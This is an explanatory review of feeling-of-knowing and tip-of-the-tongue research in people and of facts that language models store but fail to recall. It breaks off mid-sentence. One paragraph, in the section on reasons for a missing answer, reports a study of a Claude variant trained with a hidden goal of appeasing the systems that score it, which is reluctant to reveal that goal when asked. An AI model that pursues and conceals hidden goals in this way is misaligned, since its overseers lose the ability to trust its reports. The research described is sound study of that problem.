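# Can language models signal knowledge they hold but cannot articulate?

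## Knowing an answer without being able to give it

A tip-of-the-tongue state is a failure to recall a word together with the feeling that recall is close. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, a textbook chapter, opens with a memory researcher who noticed a famous actor across the aisle on a plane. The researcher could list the actor's films, including *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Godfather*, and could name one of his characters, but did not recall the name Duvall until a little later. The chapter treats the feeling that recall is close as essential, because without it a person has simply failed to recall.

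Language models also fail to give answers that they can produce under other conditions. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen2.5-72B for the word meaning the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without input from others. The model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried, and it produced the word in all 20 samples when they added that it begins with *u*. An ordinary test would have recorded only the wrong answer. The researchers describe this case as unusually clean.

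The question is whether a model that fails in this way gives any measurable sign that it holds the answer. Such a partial-access signal could appear in the model's behaviour, internal states or own reports, and would matter to anyone trying to find out what a model knows. *Before the Word* (2026), a study of naming failures in small models, limits the analogy with people to a pattern of outcomes, in which a model fails to produce a name but succeeds in a related selection task. It does not extend the analogy to a shared mechanism. Likewise, a model's "feeling of knowing" means a functional equivalent, with no claim about experience. It is a judgment, made without having the answer, that the model knows the answer or would recognise it.

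### Availability and accessibility

*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) distinguishes available information from accessible information. Information is available if memory holds it and some condition can bring it out. It is accessible if the person can produce it now, from the question as asked.

To separate the two, the psychologists played recorded word lists to high-school students around Toronto and analysed the results of 929 of them. Each list grouped its words under category names, so that "four-footed animals" came before *cow* and *rat*, and "weapons" before *bomb* and *cannon*. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words per category. Students heard a list once and then wrote down what they remembered. Half of each class wrote on blank lines, while the other half could see the category names. Both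 halves had learned the same words under the same conditions, so on average they had the same material in memory when the test began, and any difference in recall had to come from the test itself.

Students with the category names recalled more words from all nine lists, although the difference was not significant for one of the short lists. The gap was widest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where the names raised the average from roughly 16 words to roughly 35, a gain of 19.8 words, or 126%. The category names were cues that helped students recall words already in memory.

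Free association could explain part of the benefit of cues, since a student who reads "weapons" may write *bomb* without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much this could add, using a 24-word list on which cues made only a small difference. Students with cues wrote 3.1 more words than those without. On average, a word on that list had a 0.052 probability of coming up as a free association to its category, so guessing would have produced about 0.16 extra correct words. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words. The same objection applies to cues given to language models, since a first letter also narrows the candidates.

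Tulving and Pearlstone used cues instead of a recognition test because a recognition test shows people the whole word, so they can correctly say it was on the list without remembering enough to reproduce it. If a cue brings out a word and guessing cannot explain it, the word was available in memory. Failure to recall a word with a cue does not show that it was lost, because a better cue might still bring it out. In Koriat's (2000) everyday example, a person who cannot recall an acquaintance's name may recall it later or pick it out from several names.

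### Hart's recall-judgment-recognition procedure

A person can have a word in memory without knowing it is there. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether people can tell when a word is there, and the procedure became standard.

The participant first tries to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. The experimenter keeps only the questions on which recall failed. For each of these, the participant judges whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. They then take a multiple-choice test on the same questions, with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options for the planet question. If the feeling of knowing reflects what is in memory, people will choose correctly more often on the questions whose answers they expected to recognise.

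Participants give their judgment before they see any options, so it cannot rest on seeing the answer. The analysis includes only questions they failed to answer, so the judgment cannot rest on having just produced the answer either. Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found the feeling of knowing to be a relatively accurate indicator of what memory holds. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, summarise later work with many kinds of people and material as showing accuracy reliably above chance but far from perfect. Psychologists still dispute whether the feeling comes from direct access to the memory or from inference.

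Some of the inaccuracy comes from the recognition test. With four options, a person who knows nothing about a question will still guess right a quarter of the time. A person may also choose Jupiter by ruling out the other three planets, without recognising it as the answer. A few researchers have therefore replaced the multiple-choice test with a second recall attempt, in which they give the participant the first letter of the answer.

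### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens. As *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of recall failures in models, points out, a token can span several characters or a whole word. The model turns each token of the question into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer computes a new vector from the old one and from those at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. From the final hidden state at the last position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for the next token. A decoding rule selects one, the program adds it to the text, and the computation starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

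P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question gets the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated attempts can differ. Suppose the right word has a 10% chance of being drawn and a wrong word has a 60% chance. Greedy decoding will give the wrong word every time, but twenty samples have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including the right one at least once.

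Accessibility in a model is therefore a matter of degree, and an experimenter has to decide how many failed attempts are enough to call an answer inaccessible. Xia and colleagues require one greedy answer and 20 samples, all without an acceptable word. Even then, the model may sometimes produce such a word, since after 20 misses the upper 95% bound on its probability per sample is about 14%.

A language model's hidden states can carry content that never appears in the text it writes. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude has patterns of activity that are each linked to a particular word and can occur while the model writes something else. Researchers often look for such content by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states.

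A language model always produces a next token, because the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens add up to one. It can decline to answer only by writing that it does not know, and those words have to be selected over a guess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a partial account of how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes a circuit that produces a refusal by default. When the question concerns someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the refusal and the model answers. The model declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it does not know. If it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the same features can still suppress the refusal, and the model makes up an answer.

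Training contributes to this as well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word prediction and scoring by accuracy both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

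How often models guess depends on the model and the prompt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key piece of information. The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Models guess less when the prompt allows them not to answer. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models each had to classify 200 invented species and were explicitly allowed to reply "NA". The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

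So some models can reliably decline to answer, at least when the subject does not exist. A recall failure is harder to spot because the subject is real and often familiar, and the model usually gives a fluent wrong answer like "isolationism".

### Three reasons for a missing answer

A model may fail to give the right answer because it never stored the answer, because it stored the answer but did not retrieve it for this question, or because it retrieved the answer and withheld it. "Recall failure" here means only the second case.

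*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) names the first two cases. Its example is the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that gets this wrong may have no record of the fact, which is an empty shelf. Or it may have the fact but be unable to recall it from this question, which is a lost key. In that case, it can answer correctly when given the band, Oasis, and asked for the club. An accuracy score counts both cases as the same error, but fixing an empty shelf takes a larger model or more training data, while fixing a lost key takes better use of what the model already holds, for instance through later stages of training or through thinking, the text that a model generates before its final answer as extra computation.

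Withholding an answer is different from failing to retrieve it. Anthropic researchers studied a variant of Claude trained to have a hidden goal of appeasing the biases of the automated systems that score models during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it inside the model. A cue helps when a model has trouble retrieving an answer, but there is no reason to expect it to work as well when the model has learned not to give the answer. Such a model's reports about its own knowledge also deserve less trust. The term "latent knowledge" covers both cases, since in both the model holds information that its answers do not show.

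The opposite mistake is also possible. A model can choose the right word from four options by working out which one fits the definition, without having stored the word. Xia and colleagues therefore use recognition only to sort failures, and base their case for availability on what the model can produce after a cue.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good these scores are. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual rate of success, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every right answer is paired with every wrong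 answer, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model gives two right answers, with confidence 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers, with confidence 80% and 50%. The right answer is the more confident one in three of the four right-wrong pairs, all except the 60% and 80% pair, so AUROC is 0.75. Mean confidence is 70% but only 50% of the answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

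Subtracting 20 from every number would make mean confidence match accuracy and leave AUROC at 0.75, because the order does not change. A model that gave 50 to every answer would also match its accuracy on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. For someone looking for hidden knowledge, discrimination is usually the more useful property, because a consistent bias, unlike a poor ranking, is easy to correct once measured.

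The hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted can be used as a score in the same way. The hedges separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance, so a reader would learn little from the wording.

An AUROC also depends on what the score has to separate. Sadi and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones. Hart's procedure considers only questions that were not answered correctly, and the judgment has to separate answers that are in memory from answers that are not. A score can separate right answers from wrong ones well and still be useless for Hart's task, because a model gets the question wrong whether it never stored the answer or stored it and cannot retrieve it.

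## How people's feeling of knowing arises and how accurate it is

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often think they know how the missing word begins. To test whether they are right, Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, read definitions of 49 rare words to 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students. They chose words such as *sampan*, *apse* and *nepotism*, which the students would probably recognise but might not be able to recall. Students who felt sure they knew a word and were about to recall it guessed its first letter and number of syllables and listed other words that had come to mind. The researchers then read out the word, and these students marked whether it was the one they had been looking for.

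The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. Brown and McNeill could score 233 of them, in which the student recognised the word, recalled it unaided, or recalled a different word that turned out to be the one they were seeking. In these cases the students got the first letter right 57% of the time, and the number of syllables right equally often. The baseline was the words that students had listed as similar to the target in meaning only, such as *barge* and *houseboat* for *sampan*. Of these, 8% began with the right letter and 20% had the right number of syllables. First-letter guesses were also more accurate when the student was closer to recalling the word. They were right 56% of the time when the student recalled it before the researchers read it out, and 42% of the time when the student only recognised it on hearing it.

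Brown and McNeill explained this with a model of memory as a dictionary in which some entries are hard to read. The definition of *sextant*, a navigational instrument for measuring angles, put nine students into a tip-of-the-tongue state. They thought of words with similar meanings, like *compass* and *astrolabe*, and words with similar sounds, like *secant* and *sextet*. In the model, these students have found the right entry and can read its definition, but they can read only some of the word's letters, perhaps the *s* at the start and the *t* at the end. They therefore know that the word is there and can guess its form, but can't say it.

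### How much of the partial recall is real

Brown and McNeill asked for guesses only from students in a tip-of-the-tongue state, so they could not show that students without the feeling would have done worse. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) point out that someone who has never heard the name of a new cancer drug can still guess that it has three or more syllables, and will probably be right. In *What does a person in a "TOT" state know …*, they repeated the experiment in Jerusalem with 56 English-speaking students and 62 definitions, and also asked for guesses from students who said they did not know the word.

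Those students got the first letter right 10% of the time and the number of syllables right 38% of the time. Students who were in a tip-of-the-tongue state, and then recognised the word as the one they had been seeking, scored 35% and 65%. The feeling went with extra knowledge of the word, but students without it still got the number of syllables right more than half as often. Even the "don't know" guesses were better than the general frequency of letters in the language would produce. Koriat and Lieblich suggest that people use links between meaning and form, because a definition that mentions medicine or Southeast Asia narrows down what the word might look like. A correct first letter is therefore weak evidence that a person has the word in memory.

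More recent work gives less reason to trust partial recall. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, found that people volunteer more partial information in a tip-of-the-tongue state, but that it is no more accurate than at other times. According to Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion*, college students tried to answer 80 general-knowledge questions and, when they failed, gave whatever partial information they could. Averaged over several experiments, their first-letter guesses were right about 11% of the time in a tip-of-the-tongue state and 8% of the time otherwise. Yet they believed that the guess was right 58% of the time in a tip-of-the-tongue state and 7% of the time otherwise.

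Part of the disagreement with older studies is about scoring. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* explains that most of those studies divided the number of correct fragments by the number of questions, whereas Huebert and colleagues divided it by the number of fragments people offered. Suppose people offer 50 first letters on 100 questions when they have the feeling, and 10 are right. On another 100 questions, without the feeling, they offer 10 letters and 2 are right. The older method gives 10% with the feeling and 2% without it. The newer method gives 20% in both cases, because the feeling only made people more willing to answer.

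The success rate also depends on which word the guesses are scored against. Of the 772 tip-of-the-tongue states in Koriat and Lieblich's experiment, only 66 were of the kind that gave the 35% figure. In most of the others, the student was looking for a different word, or rejected the right word and could not name another. First-letter guesses in those cases matched the researchers' word only about 10% of the time. Across all groups, the success rate was roughly 16%. Without the 43 cases in which the student recalled the right word unaided, it was 12%, close to the 11% in the 2023 experiments. People do sometimes have part of the right word, but the feeling alone does not show which word that part belongs to.

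### Where the feeling comes from

Hart, who devised the standard test of the feeling of knowing, thought the feeling came from a monitor that checks directly whether memory holds the answer. Koriat (1994), in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, compares this to a computer's file directory, which the computer can use to check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would explain why the feeling predicts recognition, and it would save people from long searches for things they never learned. The feeling should also stay accurate when a search goes wrong, because the monitor does not depend on the search.

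A rival explanation is that people respond to the familiarity of the question. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Each time a problem appeared, people first judged quickly whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. At first the feeling of knowing seemed to grow with knowledge of the answers. But people practising a problem see its numbers as often as its answer, so the researchers separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw parts of them. The feeling followed exposure to the parts more closely than knowledge of the answer. A person who had often seen 23 and 27 would tend to feel that they knew the product even if they had not learned it.

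Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (1992), used word pairs to separate the effects of cue familiarity and target retrievability. The first word in each pair was the cue for the second. People who had to generate the second word while learning recalled it better than people who only read it, but their feeling of knowing was the same. Rating the pleasantness of the cue word beforehand strengthened the feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. If people sensed the answer in memory directly, their feeling of knowing should have increased after generating the second word and not after rating the cue.

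Some evidence counts against the idea that people respond to the question alone. Cleary, in *Relating familiarity-based recognition and the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* (2006), showed people a list of words and then asked general-knowledge questions, some of which had answers on the list. People could tell to some degree that an answer had been on the list even when they could not produce it. So a word in memory can affect a judgment without coming to mind, though this does not require a dedicated monitor.

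*How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) proposes a third explanation, the accessibility model. In this model, people try to retrieve the answer and judge whether they know it by what comes to mind, such as fragments of the word, associations, or memories of where they came across it. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People cannot directly check whether these clues are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

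To test this, Koriat needed material that people knew nothing about in advance. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second per string. After each string, they spent about 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words on the screen, then reported as many letters as they could remember. They earned a point for every correct letter but lost all the points for that string if they reported a wrong one, so they had reason to report only letters they believed were correct. They then rated their chance of picking out the string from eight options, and tried to do so.

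Students' feeling-of-knowing ratings rose with the number of correct letters they reported and also with the number of wrong ones. After Koriat controlled for the other type of letter, the correlations with the feeling were 0.83 for correct letters and 0.76 for wrong letters. Recognition rose with correct letters (0.61) but fell with wrong ones (−0.52). The feeling was still a useful guide overall, because 89% of the letters that students reported were correct. A simple count of the letters, right or wrong, predicted recognition about as well as the feeling did. Koriat concludes that people have no special access to what memory holds beyond the results of trying to retrieve it.

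The model has to explain why people feel more certain when they are right. In a later experiment, students gave average ratings of 94.8% after a correct answer and 84.2% after a wrong one. Under the direct-monitoring theory, this difference could be a sign that people detect the right answer. Koriat points out that correct information also comes to mind faster, and that people feel more confident about whatever comes quickly, so speed could explain the difference. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the two theories harder to tell apart, since a strong memory would produce fast and accurate retrieval under either.

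Familiarity with a question and accessibility, the amount that comes to mind, can both affect the feeling of knowing. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001), familiarity acts first. Accessibility affects the feeling only if the question is familiar enough to make the person search further.

### A strong feeling about the wrong answer

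The accessibility model predicts that some questions will reliably give people a strong feeling of knowing that is unrelated to whether they know the answer.

*Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) reports that when 36 students were asked who the first Roman emperor was, 14 answered, but none gave the correct answer, Augustus. Only 6 answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original family name, but all 6 correctly said Zimmerman. The question about Rome easily brings things to mind, perhaps Julius Caesar, the Senate and the Ides of March. According to the model, people who cannot settle on an answer will still feel that they know it, because they have all this in mind and cannot tell that it is about someone other than the first emperor. Yet nothing they have thought of would help them choose Augustus from a list. The question about Dylan leaves most people with a blank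 and hence a weak feeling of knowing, but anything that does come to mind is likely to be right.

Koriat gave the students 95 questions, many of them chosen to be deceptive. The students answered if they could, rated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, and later took the multiple-choice test. On 37 questions, most of the answers students offered were wrong. When a student's rating on these questions was in the upper half of their range, the average rating was 94.3%, but the student chose correctly only 30.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the 52 questions that mostly drew correct answers, a strong feeling was a good guide and students were only slightly overconfident.

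Koriat had expected a stronger feeling of knowing to go with worse recognition on deceptive questions, but the two were unrelated in the first experiment. In a second experiment, 30 other students had five seconds to rate their feeling of knowing for each question and were told not to search for the answer. They then chose between two options. Koriat selected deceptive and ordinary questions that had drawn about the same number of answers from the first group. Average ratings were almost identical for the two types, at 76.4% and 76.1%, but students recognised 43.9% of the answers to the deceptive questions and 73.3% of the others. This time a stronger feeling did go with worse recognition on the deceptive questions. The test made this result more likely, because the wrong option was usually the most common wrong answer from the first experiment.

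These results are hard to explain with a monitor that checks only for the correct answer. They are also hard to explain by familiarity alone, because one group of students' answers predicted when another group's feelings of knowing would be accurate. The results do not show that the feeling is usually misleading, because Koriat picked many of the questions for their tendency to mislead people, and most everyday questions do not.

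### Why the word does not come

A theory of the feeling does not have to explain why retrieval failed. *Neither Cue Familiarity nor Semantic Cues Increase the Likelihood …* (Oliver, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a split over how to define a tip-of-the-tongue state. Researchers on language production define it by a failure to produce the word, while researchers on metacognition define it by the experience. Both could be partly right, since one process might stop the word from coming while another creates the sense that it is close.

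The main account of the breakdown is the transmission-deficit model, which Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991. In this model, a speaker first selects a word by its meaning and grammar, and activation then spreads to the word's sounds. If the connection is weak, too little activation gets through, and the speaker can't retrieve the sounds of the word they have selected. American Scientist's *Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* gives the example of a teacher who meets a former student and remembers where she sat and how well she did, but not her name. If some of the sounds become active, the speaker may also know the first letter or the number of syllables. Ageing is one cause of weaker connections in the model, which fits the finding that people in their eighties have four to five times as many tip-of-the-tongue states a week as people in their twenties.

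On the blocking account, the connection may be fine but another word gets in the way. Koriat once spent a day trying to recall who wrote a book on thinking, sure that the name contained a *w* and an *n* and fairly sure of an *s*. A friend suggested Wason, who had edited a similar book. Koriat realised that the letters had come from Wason, put them aside, and eventually recalled McKellar, which contains none of them. On this account, Wason had been blocking McKellar. If the feeling of knowing came from monitoring memory directly, Koriat's would have been a response to McKellar all day, whereas in the accessibility model it came from the letters of Wason.

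The two accounts of the failure differ on whether saying a similar-sounding word should help. Saying a word that shares some of the sounds should strengthen a weak connection to them, but if the trouble is competition, it might add another competitor. James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval …*, had people read words aloud before answering general-knowledge questions. When some of the words shared sounds with an answer, people gave more correct answers and had fewer tip-of-the-tongue states. Rastle and Burke (1996), in *Priming the Tip of the Tongue*, had earlier found the same benefit when people had pronounced the answer itself in a seemingly unrelated task.

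This supports the transmission-deficit model, but it does not rule out blocking in every case, because the words that people read aloud had the right sounds but were not necessarily plausible answers, as Wason was. A better objection to blocking is that the wrong words may be an effect of the tip-of-the-tongue state rather than its cause, as in work by Kornell and Metcalfe (2006) cited in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*. People who feel that a word is close keep searching, and the search turns up other words.

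### How well the feeling predicts recognition

Psychologists usually report the accuracy of the feeling of knowing as a gamma correlation, calculated separately for each person. Like AUROC, gamma is based on pairs, here one question whose answer the person later recognised and one whose answer they did not. After excluding pairs in which the feeling was equally strong for both questions, gamma is the share in which it was stronger for the recognised answer minus the share in which it was weaker. A gamma of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

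In Koriat's 1995 experiment, gamma averaged 0.49 over all 95 questions, including those the students had answered. On the questions they left blank, which are closer to Hart's test, it was 0.39, meaning that about 70% of untied pairs were ranked correctly by the feeling of knowing. Students chose the right option 64.1% of the time when the feeling was in the upper half of their range, and 43.5% when it was in the lower half. If the two halves are about equal in size, these figures give an AUROC of about 0.60. The full ratings might do somewhat better, since splitting them into halves loses information.

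| Questions | Gamma when students answered or left a blank | Gamma for blanks only |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Mostly correct answers | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Mostly wrong answers | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The table gives averages from the same experiment and shows how much the overall figure depends on the choice of questions. Adding deceptive questions lowers the figure, so it is not a fixed property of human memory.

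Calibration also varies. On the questions they left blank, students with a strong feeling of knowing gave themselves a 91.9% chance of recognising the answer, but they recognised it only 64.1% of the time. With the four-letter strings, ratings closely matched success, with no general overconfidence. The strings had few misleading associations for students to draw on.

People are also somewhat more likely to recognize an answer after a tip-of-the-tongue state. In earlier research cited by Scientific American, people chose the correct answer 55% of the time after such a state and 42% of the time without one. The state can therefore be a modest sign that the answer is in memory, even when the first letter that comes to mind is wrong.

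The feeling may also indicate how far to trust a person's later confidence. Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto (2025), in *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity …*, asked people for the names of celebrities in one experiment and for answers to general-knowledge questions in another. When people failed to recall an answer, they reported their feeling, took a recognition test, and rated their confidence in their choice. The researchers analysed the results with an extension of signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes. Confidence distinguished better between right and wrong choices after a tip-of-the-tongue state or a strong feeling of knowing. This kind of accuracy concerns confidence in an answer already chosen, so it differs from the kind that gamma measures here.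 The experiments show an association but do not establish that the feeling caused the improvement.

### What to measure in a system that answers questions

Each theory suggests a different test for a system that fails to answer a question but gives a score for how likely it is to know the answer.

If the score comes from direct monitoring, it should be higher when the answer is in memory than when it isn't, even if the questions are equally familiar and bring up the same wrong answers. The cleanest test would be to teach the system some answers and not others, then compare the scores on questions it still gets wrong. If the score comes from familiarity, it should rise when the system has seen the terms of a question more often, whether or not it has learned the answer. Reder and Ritter's design can test this directly, by varying exposure to the parts of a question separately from exposure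 to the whole question with its answer.

Testing whether the score reflects accessibility requires a record of everything the system brings up, including wrong candidates, and how easily each one comes. If the number of candidates predicts recognition as well as the score does, there is no reason to think the score contains any further information. A score based on accessibility will look accurate on ordinary questions alone, so the test should also include questions that reliably attract wrong answers, matched with ordinary questions that attract as many answers.

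The transmission-deficit model of retrieval failure predicts that the system will have better access to the missing word's meaning than to its form, and that giving it part of the form will help it produce the rest. The blocking account predicts that the system will produce the right answer more easily once the strongest wrong answer is removed. In both cases, the researcher needs to account for guessing by running the same test on answers the system never learned. Koriat and Lieblich's students guessed 38% of syllable counts correctly for words they said they did not know.

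## Stored facts that models fail to recall

A wrong answer is a recall failure only if the model has stored the right one. Researchers cannot look a fact up in a model's parameters, so they infer that it is there from what the model does under easier conditions. They can let the model complete the text that the fact came from, show it the answer among alternatives, or use its hidden states to score candidate answers. They can also let it reason before answering, or train it further, and see whether it then gives the right answer. With any of these methods, researchers can mistake a guess or an inference for a stored fact, or miss a fact that the model has stored. Checking the training data would help, but *LUMOS* (2026) points out that researchers rarely compare their conclusions with that data.

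### Completing the original passage

To distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall, Calderon and colleagues try to recreate the conditions under which the model learned them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, and gave each model the page's text up to the answer. One passage introduces the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders, and breaks off at "along with bassist". A model passes if it continues with "Bobby Paterson". Because chat models do not always continue a text as intended, a second version of the test ends the passage with a direct question. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either version without first reasoning in writing, which could let it work out the answer.

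The researchers then asked four questions without the passage. In two direct questions, they asked which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In two reversed questions, they asked which band Paterson formed with those three members. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. It counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four. The results with and without thinking sort the facts into five profiles, shown here as percentages of facts for four of the 13 models.

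| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, recalled directly | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Stored, recalled only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Stored, not recalled even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not stored, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Not stored, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 store 95–98% of the facts. These models cannot recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and they cannot recall 11–12% even with thinking.

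The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model stores far more facts than the 1-billion-parameter one, but it also has a larger share of facts that it stores and cannot directly recall (40% of all facts tested, against 14%). The researchers conclude that scale does not necessarily improve access. However, direct recall rose from 6% to 47% of the facts each model had stored, so access did improve with size in this family.

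The gap between stored and recalled facts depends partly on the scoring rules. A fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes four out of four. GPT-5 recalls about 65% of its stored facts under that rule, and 82.9% if only the two direct questions count. Even on those questions, which require the same answer that completed the passage, the model fails to recall about one stored fact in six.

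The passage may also help a model guess, just as category names could help Tulving and Pearlstone's students. Calderon and colleagues excluded answers that seemed easy to guess from the text. The smallest Gemma model passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts, so most passages do not reveal the answer. A larger model might still guess better from the same clues, and researchers could measure this advantage by testing the models on facts that none of them had seen.

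Storage and recall differ most for rare facts. The researchers compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors about obscure subjects to models lacking the capacity to store the facts. That explanation still fits small models, but the strongest models in this study store most rare facts, and their errors come mainly from failing to recall them.

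### Reversed questions and recognition

The direction of a question affects recall more than its wording does. In 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions phrased closely to Wikipedia and natural rephrasings. But 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer stored facts on reversed questions, and GPT-5's recall rate fell from 82.9% to 74%. This is a mild form of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot produce A when given B. The Oasis example is one such case, because the model can name the club when given the band but not the band when given the club.

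With four options to choose from, the models did at least as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, and nine did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

An earlier experiment shows how recognition could succeed without a two-way association. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models on facts about invented celebrities, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had read about them. Some sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", while others put the description first. For people introduced name first, Llama 3 8B scored 2.7 out of 100 when asked for the name given the description, but it picked the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. For people introduced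 description first, it scored 86.1 on the open questions and 31.4% on the multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%. A model can therefore fail a recognition test on a fact it recalls easily.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models usually started from a name, even when the question gave a description. One had been trained on the fact that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names, it started from Xavier Pendleton, wrongly recalled that this was the composer, and chose that option. The same habit works well when the training sentences put the name first, because the model can recall the description that follows each name and choose the one that matches, without having to recall a name from a description.

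Lin and colleagues also regard the reversal curse as a problem of backward recall, but their results leave open whether the model has stored anything to recall in that direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for such stored knowledge in models that had overcome the curse through training that hides part of a sentence and has the model fill it in. This training worked only if the model sometimes had to predict the name that the reversed question would ask for. When the researchers never hid that name, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0%.

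The trained models' hidden states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a probe found no distinctive linear relation between them. This suggests that the models store the two separately, although the models were small and a more complicated relation could exist. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing its training data, so the architecture does not make the reversal curse inevitable.

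If a model needs a separate entry for each order of a fact and has learned only one, its failure on a reversed question is closer to missing knowledge than to failed recall. Real facts often appear in both orders across the training data, which may be why GPT-5 loses only nine points while the models trained on invented celebrities lose nearly everything. Failure on a direct question is better evidence of failed recall, because the model has already produced the same answer from the passage.

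Recognition is better evidence that a model stores a fact when researchers also measure it for facts the model lacks. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used the internal states of eight models to identify which of several candidate answers they recognised as correct. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for unequal numbers of each answer, was 0.70–0.87 for known items and 0.28–0.40 for unknown ones, with chance at 0.25. Recognition fell to the level of unknown items after unlearning, a procedure for removing knowledge from a trained model. A general ability to spot plausible answers would probably have survived unlearning.

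### Right answers that a thousand samples miss

One answer, or even twenty, is a narrow basis for judging what a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead ask how well the model can rank all the plausible answers to a question. For a given scoring method, they define knowledge of the answer as:

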